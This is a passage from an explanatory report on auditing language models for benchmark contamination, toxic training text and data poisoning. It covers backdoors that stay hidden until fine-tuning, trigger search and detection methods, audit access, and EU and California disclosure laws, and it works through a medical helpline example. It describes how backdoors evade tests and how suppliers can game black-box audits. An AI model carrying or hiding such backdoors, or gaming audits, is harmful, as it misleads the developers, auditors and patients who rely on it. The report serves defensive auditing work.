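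A developer could therefore test a base model, find nothing, and then bring out the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter base models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Hughes and colleagues found that some of their backdoors changed scores on a truthfulness test by up to 10 points, but a tester would need a matching clean model to notice the change.

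With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the rare string set off the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. This figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run, but it suggests that even a tester with the right trigger could miss the backdoor. The success rate for a single attempt is between 0.04% (if each successful prompt worked only once in 32 attempts) and 1.4% (if it worked every time). One attempt on each of 150 prompts, as in ToxScreen, would then produce between 0.07 and 2 hits on average.

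### Looking for the behaviour instead

A developer may care more about whether the model will do something harmful than about whether the corpus contained poison. Searching for the poisoned text doesn't require the developer to guess what the attacker wanted, and if the text comes out, it may also reveal the trigger. Searching for harmful behaviour requires a list of behaviours to look for, but it does not depend on memorisation and can also find problems with other causes.

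Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to find what triggers a known bad behaviour. They considered only meaningful triggers, such as a particular year, and not arbitrary strings. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*From Poisoned to Aware* describes a different way to use the model itself: training a poisoned model until it can state its own trigger. A tester would need to be able to train the suspect model, but could easily check the answer by trying the stated trigger. A working trigger would be convincing evidence of a backdoor, but if the trigger failed, the tester still wouldn't know whether the model had one.

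Poisoning is much easier to detect once the tester has a trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features of the models' internal activity separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. But identifying those features required prompts with the trigger, so a tester who doesn't have a trigger yet cannot use this method.

Developers can also screen inputs while the model is in use. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, propose a way to do this with text-only access, for models that sort messages into categories. The model gives a category and a short reason, and the developer checks whether the reason fits the message:

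drift = 1 − the larger of two measures of word overlap between the reason and the message

Suppose a customer writes "The kettle arrived broken", and the model labels it as praise, giving the reason "the buyer seems delighted". The reason shares no important words with the message, so the drift is 1. If the reason were "kettle arrived broken", the drift would be 0. The developer uses 256 clean messages to set a drift threshold that flags about 5% of them.

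Liu and Zou tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models that they had poisoned during fine-tuning. In every combination of model, dataset and attack, the method let fewer successful attacks through than the other detectors they tried. The method classifies one message at a time and does not determine whether anybody poisoned the model. But if the flagged messages often contained the same odd phrase, the developer would have a candidate trigger to test.

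Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue the harmful command, and a filter or a person can block it. The helpline developer could also hold back any reply that recommends a dangerous dose. This works only for harm that the filter can recognise, so advice that was slightly worse for certain patients would probably get through.

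## Could these methods serve in a safety audit?

Black-box tests can help in a safety audit, mainly by showing that a benchmark score is inflated or that a supplier's account of its data is wrong. They cannot certify that a corpus is free of hazardous or poisoned text. Someone has to examine the data itself to establish that, and the disclosure laws now in force in Europe and California don't require suppliers to publish enough for an outsider to do so.

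### What an audit asks of a test

Buyers, regulators and courts may act on an audit's findings, so they need to know how often its tests are wrong. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The audit starts from a presumption, such as "the model was not trained on this text", and whoever disputes it has the burden of proof. The auditor's threshold for rejecting the presumption then sets the false positive rate.

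With a weak test, the choice of presumption can decide the result. Suppose a membership score has an AUC of 0.55, and the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width. If auditors presume that a text was unseen and allow 5% false positives, the test will catch only about 7% of seen texts, so almost nobody could prove a violation. If they instead presume that the text was seen and allow the test to clear at most 5% of seen texts by mistake, it will also flag about 93% of unseen texts, so almost no supplier could clear itself.

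An outsider can guarantee the error rates of only a few of these methods. Tests that use randomly chosen canaries are among them, but for most other tests the auditor has to rely on error rates measured on models whose training data is public. Even sound error rates can become misleading if the auditor runs many tests and reports only the ones that flag something.

A second auditor should be able to repeat the test and get much the same answer. This is easy with downloaded weights because the file stays the same. But the supplier of a hosted model can replace it or stop returning log-probabilities at any time, so the auditor should record the model version, the date, every prompt, the sampling settings and the raw replies.

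The audit should also state which texts the auditor tested, whether the test could detect translations and paraphrases, and the smallest exposure it could have detected. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that interpreting an audit properly requires knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used.

A negative result is weaker evidence when the supplier has a motive to hide something. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows about a black-box test can change the model's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Disguised or altered training data can also defeat or discredit membership tests. Auditors should keep any new test questions private until they have finished.

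### Is access from outside enough?

Casper and colleagues think black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Queries can reveal faults but can't guarantee that a model has none, because it accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and they are unlikely to guess a backdoor's trigger.

They recommend two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's weights and internal activity. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the supplier made the model, including its documentation, source code, internal test results and training data. In their classification, only outside-the-box access lets an auditor evaluate the data. They cite audits of public datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material earlier users had overlooked. Someone who could only query a model trained on those datasets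 would have been unlikely to find the same files.

The experiments on training data suggest that access to a model's weights helps in looking for backdoors or suppressed knowledge, but adds less to ordinary membership tests, which mostly need log-probabilities.

According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

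Cen and Alur argue more cautiously that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Such access doesn't expose trade secrets, and audits that use it are cheap enough to repeat. The same audit also works on different models, even if a supplier changes its training methods. They accept that black-box access cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice, and that auditors will often need log-probabilities or other information as well. But they think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

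Both papers recommend giving auditors more than black-box access in at least some cases, so their positions are closer than their titles suggest. They differ mainly on how much more access auditors should have and how often they should have it.

Cen and Alur point out that evidence from black-box access can be attributed definitively to the AI system, but this argument is weaker for training data than for behaviour. If a model's answer to a caller includes a dangerous dose, the auditor knows that the answer came from the model, but not whether the model learned the dose from a particular document. Membership tests often fail at linking an output to the training data.

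An advantage of outside tests is that they need nobody's permission. Cen and Alur count journalists and non-profits among third-party auditors, meaning auditors the audited company has not hired. Such auditors often have the same access as any customer. Even if a supplier refuses to share its training data, it can't easily stop a customer from testing the model with half an exam question. But suppliers can make testing harder, and several have done so by removing log-probabilities or prefill.

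Others treat the tests as a complement to disclosure. The tests are much better at finding evidence against a supplier's statement than at confirming it. Suppose a supplier says it excluded a certain forum from the training data. If the model reproduces a long, obscure post from that forum, either the statement is wrong or the training data included a copy from elsewhere. But the statement could still be false even if the model reproduces nothing from the forum.

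Disclosure also improves the tests. With reliable training cutoffs, for example, Lau and colleagues would have known which of their comparison texts the commercial models could not have seen.

### What could supply the missing knowledge?

Five sources of information might answer the developer's questions more directly:

| Source | Was a named benchmark in the data? | What share was toxic? | Was any document poisoned? |
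|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Only if the supplier lists it as a dataset | Supplier need not say | No |
| California disclosure | Only if the supplier lists it as a dataset | Supplier need not say | No |
| Open, searchable corpus | Yes, though paraphrases are harder to find | Yes, by sampling | Sometimes |
| Cryptographic proof of training data | Only if someone can also search the data | Only if someone can also sample the data | Only if someone can also inspect the data |
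| Evaluator inside the laboratory | Yes, with access to the corpus | Yes, with access to the corpus | Sometimes, with access to the corpus |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, all providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that this duty began in August 2025 and that providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Their exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026.

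EU enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine suppliers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, which a developer with evidence against a supplier could use.

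Large suppliers have started to publish summaries of their training content. OpenAI dated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) 29 July, four days before enforcement began. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what a developer can expect to learn from one. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest of the three ranges on the form, and names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl. Where the form asks for the most relevant websites, OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as research repositories, legal resources and community sites. It says that it filtered the data for quality and safety, and that it may have used keywords and classifiers to remove illegal content.

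None of this shows whether a benchmark was in the data, how much toxic text remained or whether anyone checked for poisoned data. The form covers illegal content, but most insults and much hazardous biology are legal. Its most useful entry for a tester may be the latest date of data collection, which OpenAI gives as 6 August 2026. Texts written after that date could go in a reference set, though comparing old and new text has the usual problems.

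The law leaves other gaps. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, suppliers must name private third-party datasets only if the datasets are publicly known, though this rule doesn't cover datasets that rightsholders licensed commercially. Smaller suppliers need to disclose only the top 5% of their domain names or 1,000, whichever is lower. But the summary must cover every stage of training, so its scope includes benchmark questions added during fine-tuning, at least as part of a general description.

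California's AB 2013 (Civil Code section 3111) requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers 12 topics. These include the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when they were collected, and whether and why the developer cleaned them. A developer could comply with that last item by saying that it removed harmful text to make the model safer, without saying how much it found or how much its filter missed.

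PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as stopping well short of details about individual datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers the company's systems together and lists public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data.

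The law may not survive in its present form. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging it in court, arguing that it compels speech and forces the company to give up trade secrets. A district judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The appeals court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remained in force.

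Supporters of the law make a safety argument for it. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, a non-profit that backs the state, says that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that without data transparency nobody can tell whether a supplier has removed it. In a court brief summarised in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), CAIDP and several researchers add that undisclosed data can conceal benchmark contamination. Both points are sound, but disclosures on the 12 topics would not establish whether a particular model's supplier had removed the dangerous data or whether the model's training data contained benchmark material.

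The helpline developer may also have duties under the law. Popular AI explains that California counts organisations that substantially modify an AI system as developers, and that fine-tuning can count as substantial modification. A company that adapts a base model for Californian callers might therefore have to publish its own summary.

Because OLMo 2's training data is public, a developer could search it for every question in a medical benchmark, though the search might miss altered copies.

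To estimate the share of toxic text, the developer could draw 10,000 documents at random and classify them. If 2% were toxic, the standard error would be about 0.14 percentage points, before any correction for the classifier's mistakes. This estimate would be far more precise than one based on the model's output.

Random sampling would rarely find poisoned documents. If 250 were hidden among 150 million, a sample of 10,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including one. If the developer had a candidate trigger, perhaps from a backdoor scanner, searching for it would work much better because every poisoned document would contain it. A positive scan is therefore much easier to investigate when the training data is open.

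A supplier could publish a cryptographic hash of its corpus, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. This would commit the supplier to one version without revealing it. The supplier would also have to prove that it trained the model on that version. It could, for example, also publish hashes of the model's checkpoints and let an auditor pick random stretches of training to rerun.

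Suppose the supplier divides its training into 1,000 stretches and the auditor reruns 50. If the supplier lied about the data in 100 of them, it would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. If it lied about only one, it would have a 95% chance, and one stretch could easily hold a benchmark. A proof that covered every step would catch even a single false stretch, but would take much more computation to produce. It would also show only which data the supplier used, so an honest supplier that had unknowingly collected poisoned pages could still produce a valid proof. Neither the EU form nor California's list requires such a proof.

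Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors work at the supplier's offices, in a secure environment that the weights cannot leave. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. They also suggest letting auditors develop tests on mock data and a mock model, then having the supplier run them on the real ones. This could suit a contamination search, since the auditor would not need to take a copy of the corpus.

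Outside organisations such as METR, a non-profit evaluator, have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but an evaluator can test a model without seeing its training data. As of early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no audit arranged by a laboratory that had gone beyond queries and limited documentation. An evaluator with inside access could investigate contamination or poisoning properly only if the access agreement covered the pretraining corpus. A developer can ask the supplier whether the agreement does.

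### A base model for a medical assistant

The helpline developer is now considering a base model with 8 billion parameters. The supplier has released the weights but not the training data, and reports a score of 78% on a public benchmark of 1,000 medical questions. The developer can download the model and so can run every test in the table below. With a closed model, the developer could usually run only the tests in the first column, and sometimes those in the second.

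| | Text-only access | Log-probability access | Weight access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Ask the model to complete each question (under $1). Compare scores on 400 new questions (about $13,000) | Compare loss with a matched reference set, run CoDeC and test the published order (under $10) | LogitTrace, which can catch some reworded questions (under $50) |
| Toxic or hazardous text | Classify 10,000 free samples (under $50, plus a day or two of checking by hand) | Run dataset inference on one named source, such as a forum (under $10, plus several days to build a fair reference set) | Train on unrelated text, then retest hazardous knowledge (under $100) |
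| Poisoned documents | Try 24,000 candidate triggers on 150 prompts each (about $150) | Check which candidates make the next word nearly certain (under $50) | Run a trigger scanner, then test again after fine-tuning (under $100) |

These rough estimates assume 20 cents per million tokens, $3 an hour for a rented graphics processor and $100 an hour for a clinician who takes 20 minutes to write a question. Computing is cheap for a model of this size, so most of the money goes to people who can write good medical questions or assemble comparable texts. Mistakes in those two tasks are also the most likely to ruin a test.

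Before testing, the developer should look for the supplier's EU summary and note the collection date. If the model was on the market before August 2025, the summary may not exist yet. The developer should also ask the supplier in writing whether and how it searched the corpus for this benchmark.

The next job is to calibrate the tests on an OLMo 2 model of similar size. For the completion test, this takes four steps:

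1. Search the OLMo 2 corpus for medical exam questions, and sort a large collection into questions that it contains and questions that it doesn't. Close copies count as seen.
2. Check that a classifier that reads only the text cannot tell the two groups apart.
3. Run the completion test on both groups, with the prompts and settings planned for the candidate model.
4. Record how often OLMo 2 completes seen and unseen questions.

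If the corpus contains too few medical questions, the developer can train OLMo 2 further on a random half of a new set of questions. Recent training leaves a stronger trace than pretraining, so the result would be a best case for detection.

In this invented example, OLMo 2 completes 8% of seen questions and 1% of unseen ones. The candidate model completes 4.5% of the benchmark questions (45 of 1,000) and 1% of the new ones (4 of 400). Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 trials. A model of similar size from another supplier completes about 1% of both sets, so more predictable endings in the benchmark do not explain the gap.

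The candidate's gap of 3.5 points is half of OLMo 2's 7, so if it memorises text as readily as OLMo 2, it was trained on about half of the benchmark. If it memorises twice as readily, it was trained on only a quarter, and if it memorises half as readily, it was trained on the whole benchmark. The calibration therefore barely narrows down the share, but the evidence that the model was trained on some of the questions hardly depends on the calibration.

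The candidate also scores 70% on the new questions, 8 points below its published score, while two other models score the same on both sets. With 400 new questions, the margin of error is about 5 points. The developer could then write:

> "The training data very probably included some of these questions or close copies. The published score overstates the model's accuracy on new questions of this kind by roughly 3 to 13 percentage points."

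The results would not justify concluding that the supplier deliberately trained on the benchmark, that the training data included the answers, or that the model saw half of the questions.

If the model had instead completed 1% of both sets, the developer could write:

> "The test found no sign that the model had memorised these questions. If the model memorises text as readily as OLMo 2, the test would probably have detected exposure to a quarter of the benchmark or more."

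Shortening this to "the model is not contaminated" would be wrong. CoDeC and dataset inference could add to the evidence only if they had worked on medical questions in OLMo 2. They were often wrong in the study of 335 results.

Suppose a classifier flags 3% of the candidate's free samples as toxic and 2% of OLMo 2's. The developer also classifies a random sample of OLMo 2's corpus and finds that 1% of it is toxic. Halving the candidate's figure to estimate that 1.5% of its corpus is toxic would be unjustified, because nothing shows that the same ratio applies to a different model. The developer could write that the candidate "produced toxic text in about 3% of unprompted samples, compared with 2% for OLMo 2", which describes the model's output. A statement about the candidate's corpus would need the supplier's data.

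A rise in the model's scores on hazardous biology after training on unrelated text would be useful, because the developer could then write that the model "has hazardous knowledge that it did not show at first". The knowledge might have come from a few dangerous documents or from many ordinary papers. A medical assistant needs to know a lot of biology, so the developer should decide in advance which subjects count as hazardous.

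The search for poison permits the least. The developer can first train a harmless backdoor into a copy of OLMo 2 to check that the scanner is working. If the scanner then finds nothing in the candidate, the developer could write:

> "The scan found no short phrase that causes a fixed response. Nobody has shown that this scanner can find backdoors from pretraining."

The developer should repeat the scan after fine-tuning the model on medical conversations, because a backdoor may start to work only then. If a candidate trigger reliably produces harmful advice, the developer can report that the model has a dangerous hidden behaviour and reject the model. To claim that somebody poisoned the corpus, the developer would need more evidence, such as the planted documents, and only the supplier can search this model's corpus for them.
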